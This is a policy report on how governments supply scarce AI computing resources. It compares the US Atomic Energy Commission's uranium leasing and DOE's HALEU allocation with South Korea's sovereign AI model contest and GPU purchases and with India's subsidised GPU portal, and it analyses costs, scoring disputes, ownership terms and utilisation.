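The government had a monopoly but still forecast demand badly. In the 1970s the AEC and its successors spent billions of dollars on enrichment, expecting demand to soar. In 1974 the government also stopped taking new orders, which pushed foreign governments to develop their own plants. US reactor orders stopped after 1978. Montange wrote that official forecasts had been wrong by a factor of about 10, and that the government wanted to write off about $4 billion of its $7.5 billion investment. Taxpayers bore that loss. A government that builds a large computing centre based on a demand forecast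 takes a similar risk.

### Promoter and regulator in one agency

The AEC had to encourage companies to use nuclear energy and also protect the public from them. GAO's 1967 report listed the officials responsible for "Operating and Promotional Functions" and "Licensing and Regulatory Functions" under the same chairman, Glenn Seaborg.

This gave the AEC conflicting incentives. Closing a careless plant could delay government projects and discourage other companies from entering the industry, but leaving it open put the public at risk. Publicising the plant's failings would also embarrass the AEC, which had chosen to supply it. NUMEC was processing uranium for the government's rocket programme while government inspectors were criticising its records.

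GAO blamed the weak oversight at NUMEC on the AEC's reliance on financial responsibility, its lack of clear standards and its habit of praising small improvements after finding serious problems. It did not find that the AEC's promotion of nuclear power was a cause. Some of these failures might have happened under a separate regulator too. There was also a case for keeping the work in one agency, since officials who ran enrichment plants understood uranium better than outsiders did.

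The conflict became harder to defend as reactors grew larger. At public hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the AEC's own laboratories questioned its standards for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor core from melting if a pipe breaks. Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and enrichment went to another new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

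### Scarce fuel for new reactors

The Department of Energy now supplies private developers with high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20% U-235. Many new reactor designs need it so that they can be smaller or run longer between refuellings. In January 2026 the United States had no commercial source of HALEU. Its only HALEU enrichment line, a demonstration plant owned by the department and operated by the company Centrus, had produced about 900 kg, according to Power Magazine's *DOE Issues $2.7B Orders to Scale Domestic Nuclear LEU and HALEU Enrichment*. The department can also make HALEU from surplus government uranium, including material meant for defence.

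Congress ordered the department to set up a supply programme in 2020. It later told it to seek to make 21 tonnes available by 30 June 2026, excluding anything needed for national security. The Department of Energy's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU) Allocation Process* explains how officials choose recipients. They consider whether:

- the project already has government funding or a partnership with the department;
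- it would help build a fuel supply chain, advance research, deploy new reactors or serve certain other public aims;
- it has a detailed schedule, including for licensing;
- the applicant can make the fuel, transport it and store it legally;
- the department has enough uranium in the right form, and what the award would mean for other requests.

The law gives priority to two demonstration reactors, one by TerraPower and one by X-energy. If there is not enough HALEU, the department favours the projects it thinks will best advance its missions.

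The department received requests from 15 companies before the first round, according to World Nuclear News' *DOE selects first recipients of HALEU*. It has announced three rounds:

| Round | Recipients | Purposes |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kairos Power, Radiant, TerraPower, TRISO-X (part of X-energy), Westinghouse | Included the two priority reactors and Radiant's test reactor |
| August 2025 | Antares, Standard Nuclear, Abilene Christian University with Natura Resources | A small test reactor, a fuel production line and a university reactor |
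| July 2026 | NASA, Radiant | A mission to Mars and a small reactor for a Space Force base in Colorado |

These awards are conditional commitments. Before the department hands over HALEU, a recipient must sign a contract, obtain an NRC licence to possess the material, and arrange transport, storage, fuel fabrication and disposal. It should then report its progress every quarter against agreed milestones. If a project falls far behind, the department can take back its HALEU allocation and give it to a more urgent project. This lets the department act against hoarding, though its power will be weaker once a company has turned the uranium into fuel for its own reactor design.

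The fuel manufacturer BWXT (2026) reported that it shipped more than 100 kg of HALEU oxide for the programme in December 2025, less than a week after learning that the receiving site had regulatory approval. The timing suggests that approval, not uranium supply, determined when that developer got its material.

BWXT also made the fuel for Antares' Mark-0 test reactor, which achieved a sustained chain reaction on 4 June 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Antares signs BWXT TRISO fuel deal for microreactors* (2026). The reactor produced no electricity. The first fuel for Radiant's test reactor had reached Idaho National Laboratory by early July, according to World Nuclear News' *TRISO fuel delivered for Kaleidos reactor experiment* (2026).

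BWXT's shipment is about 0.5% of the 21 tonnes, and the reports on Antares and Radiant do not give quantities. These deliveries therefore show that the programme can get fuel to a reactor, but not that it is close to its target.

The wait for commercial supply has also grown. The Department of Energy's *HALEU Allocation Process* (2025) gave about 2027 as the date for domestic commercial capacity, but the current version gives about 2030. Developers are already arranging private supplies for that period. Centrus plans to start delivering HALEU to the reactor company Oklo in 2029, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo HALEU agreement to support reactor deployment* (2026). Antares has a contract with a British plant due to open in 2031.

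The department's role partly revives the conflict between promoting and regulating nuclear power that Congress tried to end in 1974. The department gave Antares fuel while under presidential orders to help get three test reactors running by 4 July 2026, and it authorises Antares' reactor tests in Idaho. The NRC still licenses ordinary commercial reactors.

### Where chips resemble uranium

A government that lends AI chips can use some of the AEC's methods. Chips are often scarce, officials can count them, and an owner that keeps title can demand them back. The Westinghouse contract let the AEC repossess its uranium 180 days after the work ended, and a ministry could write a similar clause for GPUs. It could also adopt the HALEU programme's milestones and its power to reallocate supplies from delayed projects.

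The AEC's prices would not suit chips, because chips lose value quickly. Uranium that a company returns unused and uncontaminated keeps nearly all its value, so a charge of 4.75% a year could cover the cost of the money tied up in it. The same charge on a $36,000 GPU would be $1,710 a year, or about 20 cents an hour of constant use. After five years the government would have collected $8,550 and would get back an outdated chip. The defence rent formula, which gives $1.00 an hour for the same GPU, comes closer to covering the loss in value.

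The AEC was also the only domestic supplier of enriched uranium, so a reactor company that disliked its terms could not buy elsewhere. An AI developer with enough money, by contrast, can rent chips from a private cloud company.

Compute is easier to control than uranium in one respect, because developers can use it remotely. The AEC had to send uranium to NUMEC's plant in Apollo and then rely largely on the company's records. A public computing centre can keep its chips in its own building, log every hour of use and close an account immediately. However, the log alone would not show what the developer was building.

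## South Korea's public GPUs for competing model developers

In August 2025, South Korea's government began a contest in which Korean companies train large AI models with public GPUs, data and money. It scores the models about every six months and stops supporting the companies that score low.

The Ministry of Science and ICT announced the contest, the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which many applications can be built. The ministry wanted models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without depending on a foreign AI company. It also wanted them to reach about 95% of the performance of the best models released in the previous six months, according to Segye Ilbo's *‘독파모’ 산업특화 재편*. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung recalled in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks amid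 confusion over sovereign model* that Korea was severely short of GPUs at the time and few companies were trying to build their own models.

### How the contest works

Fifteen consortia applied. Officials cut them to ten after reading the applications, and in August 2025 they chose five, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026), in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, an analysis written for investors, described what the government provided in the first round:

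- **GPUs.** The government rented capacity equal to about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver and gave it to the other three teams.
- **Data.** It spent about $45 million, mostly on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts for all the teams to share. Each team also received about $2 million to buy data of its own.
- **Recruitment.** It offered each team about $1.4 million to hire researchers from abroad. Only Upstage accepted.

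SK Telecom and Naver were therefore renting out the computers their rivals used in the contest. Kan and colleagues put the contest's budget at about $350 million, which is tiny by the standards of leading US developers.

The ministry has since increased the compute. Its support rose from about 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in the first half of 2026 to about 1,000 in the second half, as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. A ministry official estimated that renting this capacity for six months would cost about 40 billion won per team (Ahn (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*). Half a year has about 4,380 hours, so the price works out as:

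40 billion won ÷ (1,000 GPUs × 4,380 hours) ≈ 9,100 won per GPU-hour

That is about $6.80, a little more than the $5.60 that Sastry and colleagues estimated for an H100 in 2023, but the B200 is a newer and faster chip.

The ministry scores each model out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks (standard tests of a model's abilities), 35 for expert review and 25 for user evaluation. Under the original plan, the number of teams would fall from five to four, then three, then two by the end of 2026. The two winners would each receive about 1,000 GPUs to develop their models further.

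These arrangements give the ministry much more influence over the product than a lender of equipment usually has. It can decide what counts as a Korean model, reward the qualities it wants and move GPUs from weak teams to strong ones. The application guidelines also let it adjust or suspend support if its budget changes. Korean contestants have accepted in advance that their GPUs may not arrive, whereas a US defence contractor could ask for more time or money if that happened with GPUs it had been promised.

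### Naver and the Qwen encoders

NC AI came last in the first evaluation, in January 2026. The ministry had planned to drop only one team, but it also excluded Naver Cloud because of two components in Naver's model.

Naver's model could handle images and sound as well as text. It used encoders, neural networks that convert pictures or recordings into numbers a language model can process. Naver had taken the vision and audio encoders from Qwen, a family of models made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

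The ministry allowed contestants to copy a foreign design but required them to train every component themselves from scratch, including auxiliary ones. Naver replied that the encoders were separate from its main language model, and that it had already developed its own and could swap them in at any time. The ministry refused to reinstate Naver.

The ministry had a reasonable case for a strict rule. A developer that cannot train its own encoders depends on someone else for the next version, and the contest was supposed to end that dependence. The timing is harder to defend because, according to Kan and colleagues, the ministry settled which open-source parts were acceptable only after the teams had submitted their models. If Naver did have its own encoders ready, it could have complied with a clear rule in August 2025 with little difficulty.

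With two teams gone, the ministry had one place to fill. It opened an additional selection process that was not in its original rules, which drew complaints of unfairness. In February 2026 it chose a consortium led by Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees. Officials praised Motif for designing core parts of its models itself, according to The Korea Herald's *Motif Technologies joins sovereign AI foundation model project*.

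### Why Motif lost

The four teams released new models in July 2026, and the ministry announced the results on 18 August. It eliminated Motif, whose model had the best benchmark scores.

At first the ministry published only averages and ranges, saying that detailed scores might harm the companies. Motif accepted the decision, then filed a formal objection nine days later, as Yoo (2026) described in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'*. The ministry released the totals that evening:

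| Team | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Total score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 |

The index in the middle column comes from Artificial Analysis, a private company in San Francisco that runs nine tests on each model and combines the results. The index counted for 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The other 15 came from a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a Korean public body.

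Motif complained that its lead of 16 index points over LG had shrunk to about four points in the contest. This seems to be because the index is out of 100 but was worth only 25 points in the contest. Motif's score of 47.4 became about 11.9 points (47.4 × 0.25), and LG's 31 would have become about 7.8.

On a scale that gave the best model all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with about 77.6. LG would then have been eliminated instead.

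Motif lost its advantage in the other two parts of the evaluation. LG had the lowest benchmark score of the four teams but came first with the experts, according to Lee Seung-woo (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다*. Together with the ranges the ministry published, this is enough to estimate LG's marks:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Motif | LG (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 24.6 | 20.6 |
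| Expert review | 35 | 27.1 | 29.5 |
| User evaluation | 25 | 14.1 | 18.9 |
| Total | 100 | 65.8 | 69.0 |

Motif lost about twice as many points with the users as with the experts, though much of the criticism has been about the experts. If the ministry had ignored the expert review, Motif would still have finished last, by less than a point.

Ryu explained that Motif had outstanding technology but did less well on usability and applicability. The ministry wanted models that companies and public bodies would adopt. Before the second round, it had raised usability's weight in the expert review from 10 points to 15. It said it had published the criteria and the teams had agreed to them, according to The Korea Times' *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (2026).

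Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, largely defended the result in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). The index tests models only in English, and Motif came last on the NIA's Korean-language test. Lee also warned that if the index decided the contest, every team would spend public money climbing a foreign company's leaderboard.

That risk is real, although there is no evidence that Motif cheated. The company had bought a dataset related to the index but said it did no special training to raise its score. Artificial Analysis checked at the ministry's request and reported no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting to the tests.

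Kan and colleagues called Motif's last place "baffling". They objected that the experts gave marks for vague qualities such as "future plans" and "ecosystem impact", which favour large companies. They had also heard that some reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, even though the contest requires teams to publish their technology. Even Lee Seung-hyun thought that written assessments by ten experts were a weak basis for 35 points, and wanted the ministry to measure usability by how often a model completes set tasks.

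The users knew whose model they were testing, according to Kan and colleagues. Most Koreans know LG and SK Telecom, but few would have heard of Motif, so it may have lost some points because of its name. Ordinary citizens controlled 10 of the 25 user points. The ministry drew 200 of them at random from about 1,400 applicants, and 185 took part. The ministry said their votes did not change the outcome, but the professional users, who controlled the other 15 points, may also have favoured familiar names. A blind test would have removed this doubt with little extra effort.

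The ministry promised to decide on Motif's objection within 15 days. In October the same three teams were still the only contestants. Motif keeps its model and can apply to other public programmes, but Ryu said that offering it special help would not be appropriate. Kan and colleagues feared that Motif might have to leave Korea to find money and chips. They estimated that all the compute for its model, including experiments, cost about $15 million, roughly half of what the ministry is now spending on GPUs for each remaining team in a single round.

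Elimination can also damage a company beyond the loss of its GPUs. *논란 이어진 ‘국대 AI’ 판 바꾼다* (Cho and Min, 2026) reported that share prices had plunged after eliminations and that capable firms now carried a stigma. A developer with a good reputation might reasonably decide that free GPUs are not worth the risk of a public defeat.

### The final round and a larger programme

The third evaluation is under way, and the ministry plans to choose two winners from LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage in mid-February 2027. Ryu has said that the project has always had to pursue a changing target because AI changes so quickly. Some academics want firmer criteria, including Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University, who argued that companies need specific targets and milestones to prepare properly and accept the result (Seo, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게*).

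LG has already responded to its poor benchmark results. In November it opened K-EXAONE 2.5, a further-trained version of its second-round model, to developers for free. In LG's tests, overall performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70% since July (The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026)). The new version supports two languages, down from ten. The contest clearly influences what developers work on, and it may lead them to drop features that earn no points.

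The ministry has decided that the contest is too small to produce a model among the world's best. Ryu said the gap had widened since April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos model. The ministry has proposed spending 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) in 2027 on a separate programme for frontier AI, meaning models as capable as the best in the world. Cho (2026) reported in *국가대표 AI ‘투트랙’ 재편* that about 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won would buy training data. Another 25 billion won would help recruit 20 researchers from abroad.

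Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly in October that officials had first considered giving this work to the contest's two winners. They decided that a jump from about 1,000 GPUs to more than 10,000 would look like favouritism (Lee Kyung-tae (2026), in *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자*). The ministry now plans to hold a new call for applicants and to invest in the project as a shareholder. Unlike a loan of GPUs, a shareholding would give the state a lasting claim on the results, but the ministry has not decided how large the public stake will be.

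The ministry says it will keep supporting the two winners and may give them priority in the new programme. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubted that both programmes were needed, because companies and public bodies would probably choose the stronger model once it existed (The Korea Times' *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026)).

Contestants have a more immediate worry, which is that the support for the winners might change. Officials said in the autumn that it might, then said that it would continue as planned. An employee of one start-up in the contest complained to Segye Ilbo that companies had committed large resources and would bear all the risk of a change in policy. Asked whether the ministry had designed the project badly, Ryu replied, "What expert could have predicted a situation like this year's?" The technology was hard to predict,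 but the guidelines had already placed this uncertainty on the contestants, which are less able to absorb it than the government is.

### Public GPUs in private clouds

The government rented GPUs for the contest's first round and has since bought its own. It has no large cloud service to run them, so it pays Korean cloud companies to buy the chips, install them in their own data centres and operate them. In return, the companies keep some of the chips for their own business.

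The first purchase, in 2025, cost about 1.46 trillion won. The OECD's database of AI policies breaks it down by company in an entry that Korea's national contact point submitted, *South Korea National AI GPU Infrastructure Initiative* (2026):

| Company | GPUs bought | For public use | Kept by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 B200s | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Naver Cloud | 3,056 H200s | 2,296 | 760 |
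| Kakao | 2,424 B200s | 2,040 | 384 |
| Total | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |

The government chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS and Elice Group for a second GPU purchase in June 2026, worth about 2.08 trillion won. *The State Is Paying for AI. What Does the Public Own?* (Kim, 2026), an article in the local outlet Breeze in Busan, puts the total at 9,704 GPUs, with 6,376 for public use and 3,328 for the companies. Naver has done well as a supplier despite its exclusion from the model contest.

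Dividing the cost of each purchase by the number of GPUs for public use gives:

2025: 1.46 trillion won ÷ 10,456 ≈ 140 million won (about $104,000)

2026: 2.08 trillion won ÷ 6,376 ≈ 326 million won (about $243,000)

The cost per public GPU rose about 2.3 times, but the two orders were for different chips, so the increase does not show that the government got a much worse deal. The first order consisted of H200s and B200s. The second had 7,688 newer B300s and 2,016 Vera Rubin GPUs, all of which went to public use. Vera Rubin GPUs are expensive, and the proposed budget for 2027 allows about 390 million won for each. But each will also do more work in an hour than an H200, which the cost per GPU does not take into account.

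The companies also kept a larger share of the second order, 34% compared with 20% of the first. The cost per GPU, counting all the GPUs in each order, rose by a factor of 1.9, from about 111 million won to 214 million. The companies' larger share accounts for the rest of the increase.

The cloud companies keep those chips partly as compensation for providing buildings, electricity, cooling, networks, storage and engineers for several years. If the second contract requires more of these services than the first, a larger share of the chips may be fair. Kim pointed out that the ministry has not published a financial model showing how the retained chips correspond to the companies' obligations, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was good.

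Buying may still be cheaper than renting. The ministry estimates that renting one GPU for six months costs 40 million won, so the 140 million won it spent per public GPU in 2025 would cover about 21 months of rent. Buying should therefore save money if the chips stay in use for longer than that and the price includes enough years of service.

Universities, research institutes and companies can apply for the public GPUs through a single online platform. Officials judge the proposals and can reassign idle capacity. The ministry plans to decide by the end of 2026 how to allocate about 29,000 GPUs it has bought or ordered.

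Owning these chips gives the government less control than it might seem, because the cloud companies run the user accounts, the software that schedules jobs, and the storage that holds training data and half-finished models. While its GPUs are free, a start-up may build its product around one company's databases and other tools. When the public support ends, moving may cost more than staying, even if another cloud has cheaper GPUs. Kim suggested that the government require the companies to hand over users' files in documented formats and to help users until their software works elsewhere.

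The companies already record how many hours users receive and use, how long users wait and how often jobs fail. Kim argued that the ministry could publish totals without revealing anything about individual models. Without these totals, the public knows how many GPUs the state has bought but not how much use developers get from them.

### The National AI Computing Center

The government also planned a large computing centre, the National AI Computing Center. Under the original design, public institutions would own 51% of the company that built and ran it, and private investors would own 49%. The centre would give universities, start-ups and model developers computing they could not otherwise afford, and would let Korean chip designers test their processors on a large scale.

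The government held two tenders and received no viable bid. Kim attributed the failure to a mismatch between the risk private investors would have taken and the authority they would have had. They would have had to finance much of the construction, buy chips that quickly lose value, and serve users who could not pay commercial prices. The state could have outvoted them on any decision because they would have been minority shareholders.

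In September 2025 the government reopened the competition on terms more favorable to investors. It cut the public stake to below 30%, relaxed the requirement to install Korean processors and dropped a disputed condition on the state's shares. Only one consortium, led by Samsung SDS, applied, and it signed the agreements in May 2026.

| Shareholder | Original plan | Agreement of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
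| Public institutions | 51% | 29% (116 billion won) |
| Samsung SDS | – | 30% (120 billion won) |
| Other private investors | – | 41% (164 billion won) |
| All private investors | 49% | 71% (284 billion won) |

The project is worth about 2.5 trillion won, so the public institutions' initial investment covers less than 5% of it. The centre should have room for 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028.

The public shareholders could have won any ordinary vote with 51% of the votes, but with 29% they cannot block even a major change if the other shareholders vote together, because Korean company law requires only a two-thirds majority for decisions such as amending a company's articles. The public side now depends on whatever special rights it negotiated in the shareholder agreement. The government has not published the full terms, including how many directors the public side appoints, which decisions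 need its consent and how much capacity the centre must reserve for public purposes.

If GPUs become scarce in 2029, a bank might offer the full market price for 2,000 that universities are using at a discount. A company with a public majority could refuse the offer, but under the new structure, the universities would keep their GPUs only if the agreement guarantees them that capacity or lets the public shareholders veto the sale. Some consortium members may also sell construction, telecommunications or cloud services to the centre they partly own, and the public shareholders may not have enough votes to stop a contract that overpays them.

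Still, the public majority never took effect, because no one was willing to build the centre on those terms. The government could have kept its majority by paying for more of the project and accepting more of the losses, but it gave up votes to attract private money. Whether that was a good deal depends on the unpublished parts of the agreement, and the government had only one bidder, so it had no other offer to compare.

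### What the public may do with the models

The contest's teams publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the models and run them. The licences differ most on whether a company may pass on a modified copy. Kim reviewed three of them in July 2026:

| Model | Run, modify and use commercially | Supply a modified copy to other companies commercially |
|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (SK Telecom) | Yes | Yes, with the required notices |
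| Solar Open 2 (Upstage) | Yes | Yes, if its name begins with "Solar" and it displays "Built with Solar" |
| K-EXAONE (LG AI Research) | Yes | Only with a separate agreement with LG |

A.X K1 was SK Telecom's earlier model, and the company entered its successor, A.X K2, in the second round.

A small Korean company might adapt each model to summarise medical records and sell copies for hospitals to run on their own computers. It could start selling the A.X K1 and Solar Open 2 versions at once, though it would have to advertise Upstage's role in Solar Open 2. To sell the K-EXAONE version, it would first have to negotiate an extra agreement with LG, which could ask for a fee or refuse. It would not need that agreement if it used K-EXAONE only for its own internal work.

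LG can reasonably defend this restriction because it spent its own money as well as the public's, and under a looser licence a larger company could profit from the model without paying for any of its training. But taxpayers also helped pay for K-EXAONE, and other Korean businesses get less from it than from A.X K1. The ministry scores models partly on the team's contribution to the wider AI industry, but it has not required a common licence. Kim proposed that developers who receive more support should owe the public more. In exchange for a large grant of GPUs, for example, a developer might give the government a permanent licence to use its model in certain public services. A ministry could then keep using the model even if the developer changed its licence or stopped supporting it.

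SK Telecom chose the Apache License 2.0 for A.X K1. This standard open-source licence gives permanent copyright permission to anyone who follows its terms, but disclaims warranties and most liability. A company that adapted the model to produce a hospital's summaries would therefore have difficulty recovering its losses from SK Telecom if the summaries were dangerously wrong.

The size of K-EXAONE 2.0 is another obstacle. The model has about 750 billion parameters and needs several powerful GPUs to run, so many companies that are free to download it cannot use it. LG opened K-EXAONE 2.5 as a free online service partly for this reason. A company that relies on the service needs no GPUs, but it has no copy of the model to use if LG starts charging or shuts the service down.

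## India's subsidised GPU hours from private clouds

India's government lowers developers' computing bills without owning most of the chips. Private cloud companies buy GPUs and list them on a public portal, and the government pays part of the bill when an approved applicant rents them. In South Korea, the government pays for the public GPUs itself.

The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of up to Rs 10,371.92 crore (about $1.2 billion; a crore is 10 million) over five years. Compute received the largest share, Rs 4,563.36 crore, and "Safe & Trusted AI" received Rs 20.46 crore, or 0.2% of the total, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a minister's answer to the upper house of parliament.

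### Prices, applicants and recipients

IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, invites cloud companies to bid an hourly price for each type of GPU. The lowest bids averaged nearly Rs 115 per GPU-hour over the first three rounds, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*. The government normally pays 40% of the price and the user pays the rest.

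By March 2026 the companies had offered 38,231 GPUs, almost four times the original target of 10,000. Minister Jitin Prasada told parliament that start-ups and academics could rent them for around Rs 65 (about 75 US cents) an hour (*IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026)).

That average leaves out some high-end GPUs, according to an answer to the Parliament of India, so it understates what a developer pays to train a large model. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025) gives the subsidised price of an H100 as Rs 92 an hour in July 2025. That is about 60% of the lowest H100 bid that May, Rs 153, which fits the 40% rule.

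Applicants register on the portal and submit a proposal that explains their technical approach, the expected impact and the computing they need. The portal automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days. Larger requests go to a committee, which accepts them from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions around the 10th of the next, according to IndiaAI. A developer who applies on the 1st waits about 40 days for a decision.

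Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) argues that this delay comes with the subsidy. Cheap compute is limited, so officials have to ration it, and the vetting replaces a financial barrier with an administrative one.

The 190 projects approved by March 2026 went to:

| Recipient | Projects |
|---|---|
| Government entities | 78 |
| Start-ups and small or medium-sized businesses | 46 |
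| Early-stage start-ups | 30 |
| Academia and researchers | 27 |
| Students | 5 |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 |

Government bodies had slightly more projects than all the businesses combined. But projects vary enormously in size, so these counts are weak evidence of who received most of the compute.

### The award to Sarvam

The largest known award went to Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages. It received 4,096 H100s from the cloud company Yotta, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. The bill was Rs 246.71 crore, of which the government covered Rs 98.68 crore:

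98.68 ÷ 246.71 = 40%

Press reports collected on the personal site veda.ng put the length of the award at six months. If Sarvam had all the chips for the whole period, it received:

4,096 GPUs × 4,380 hours ≈ 17.9 million GPU-hours

The full price is about Rs 138 per GPU-hour, in line with the bids for H100s. Under the assumptions Sastry and colleagues used for an H100, this many hours would yield about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, nearly as many as they cited for training GPT-4. The award was therefore large enough for a serious training run, at least by 2023 standards.

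It is less clear whether Sarvam had to pay the other 60%. The same article, citing an unnamed person familiar with the scheme, reported that developers of foundation models get a 100% subsidy and that the 40% rate is for other work. But the article's own figures for Sarvam show 40%. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), an official briefing, says that the state supports up to 25% of start-ups' compute costs through a mix of grants and equity. The 100% rate remains unconfirmed, and 40% is the best-supported figure for Sarvam.

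IndiaAI told applicants that it would fund models first through grants or compute credits, issued as developers met milestones, and later through equity. The Economic Times reported that Sarvam gave the government compulsorily convertible debentures, a form of debt that must turn into shares, apparently in return for its support. According to the Free Press Journal, the government expected them to become a 1% to 2% stake in the company during a funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion.

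The reported stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, but the 40% subsidy came to only about $11 million of a bill of about $29 million. The state may have covered more than 40%, or the debentures may convert at a discount, which is common for such debt. Outsiders cannot tell which because the contract is not public.

A stake of 1% or 2% would give taxpayers a share of Sarvam's success but almost no say in its decisions. Developers also keep the intellectual property in their models, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The state's right to use the models may be more useful. Abhishek Singh, who runs the mission, said that developers could sell their models but that the government would "retain full autonomy to use it for public good" (Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*). Ordinary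 users of the portal have fewer obligations, and Takshashila found that they do not have to share their models or data.

### GPUs committed, assigned and used

In March 2026, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reported that users were running only a fifth of the portal's GPUs. The figures behind such reports come from a letter that IndiaAI sent to its cloud providers. The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng repeated its three numbers:

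| What the letter counted | GPUs | Share of committed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by the cloud companies | 33,099 | 100% |
| Assigned to approved users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Used by those users | 7,418 | 22% |

Users were running 59% of the GPUs assigned to them (7,418 of 12,638). Of the 25,681 unused GPUs, 20,461 (about 80%) had not been assigned to anyone, and the other 5,220 were assigned but not in use.

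The 22% is only an approximate utilisation rate, because a company can commit a GPU before installing it. In June 2025 the companies had installed about 17,300 GPUs, roughly half the number the government was advertising, and two of the first ten providers had not yet deployed theirs, according to Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*. If some of the 33,099 were still not installed when IndiaAI wrote its letter, users were running more than 22% of the installed GPUs. The figure could also overstate how heavily the GPUs were used, because one that a user has switched on may be doing very little work.

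The letter's total is also about 5,000 below the number Prasada gave parliament in March, and the ministry had not published the three figures itself by August. The figures are good evidence that the mission's own users were not using most of the GPUs, but only a rough measure of how many.

The official count of GPU-hours must leave out some large awards, probably those to foundation-model developers. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects and 9.3 million GPU-hours, which 38,231 GPUs could deliver in about ten days. But Sarvam's award alone was apparently almost twice that size. IndiaAI's portal page *Number of Our Users* also put the total subsidy allocated at Rs 1,325.87 crore. Over 9.3 million hours, that would be more than Rs 1,400 an hour, about ten times the full hourly price of an H100.

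### Slow approval or weak demand

Telecomlive blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and a shortage of money among users. The shortage of money most obviously explains the 5,220 GPUs that had users but were idle. It may also explain some of the other unused GPUs, because a start-up that cannot pay its 60% share has little reason to apply.

The terms of use put some developers off. In *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate said a seven-day cap on leases made it risky to fine-tune models (train existing models further for a particular task). Kate also said more than 60% of the start-ups asking for GPUs want to run models rather than train them. Short leases suit those start-ups even less, because they need steady capacity.

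Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research and development body at the Indian Institute of Science, thought too many of the GPUs were better at running models than at training advanced ones. That mix should suit most of the start-ups Kate described, so it cannot be the main reason for low use. Subbarao also wanted providers to guarantee reliability, citing past failures at AIRAWAT, a public AI supercomputer.

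Many Indian companies may not need the GPUs. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven*, published in October 2026, found that India was building AI compute faster than it could use it. Big Indian IT firms serve clients in many countries and so prefer global clouds, and few Indian start-ups train models, according to the Financial Express' summary of Rhodium's analysis, *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Most AI products that Indians use are foreign and run on foreign companies' clouds. Indian AI start-ups raised only $1.3 billion in a year.

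Sunil Gupta, the chief executive of Yotta, complained of limited uptake as early as July 2025, despite the subsidised prices (Mint's *Homegrown cloud firms surge on AI infrastructure boom*). Yotta then supplied about half the GPUs, so it was well placed to judge demand, though it had an interest in persuading the government to buy more.

IndiaAI could show whether slow approval or weak demand is the main problem by publishing how many GPU-hours developers request each month and how long they wait. Slow approval would produce a long queue of applicants waiting for chips, while weak demand would produce a short one.

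"There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now," one official told Business Standard. Officials agreed to let providers sell capacity to customers abroad at commercial rates. In a new round for 10,000 GPUs, the government also plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and pass it on to applicants.

This would reverse who pays for idle chips. Gupta said in Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission* that the government had chosen to let service providers "take on the investment risks". Until now an unused GPU has mainly cost the company that bought it. If the state bought every hour of the new GPUs at the average lowest bid, it would pay:

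10,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours × 5 years × Rs 115 ≈ Rs 5,000 crore

That is more than the mission's entire compute budget, although buying cheaper or fewer chips would reduce the cost. If applicants then used only 22% of the hours, taxpayers would pay for the unused 78%.

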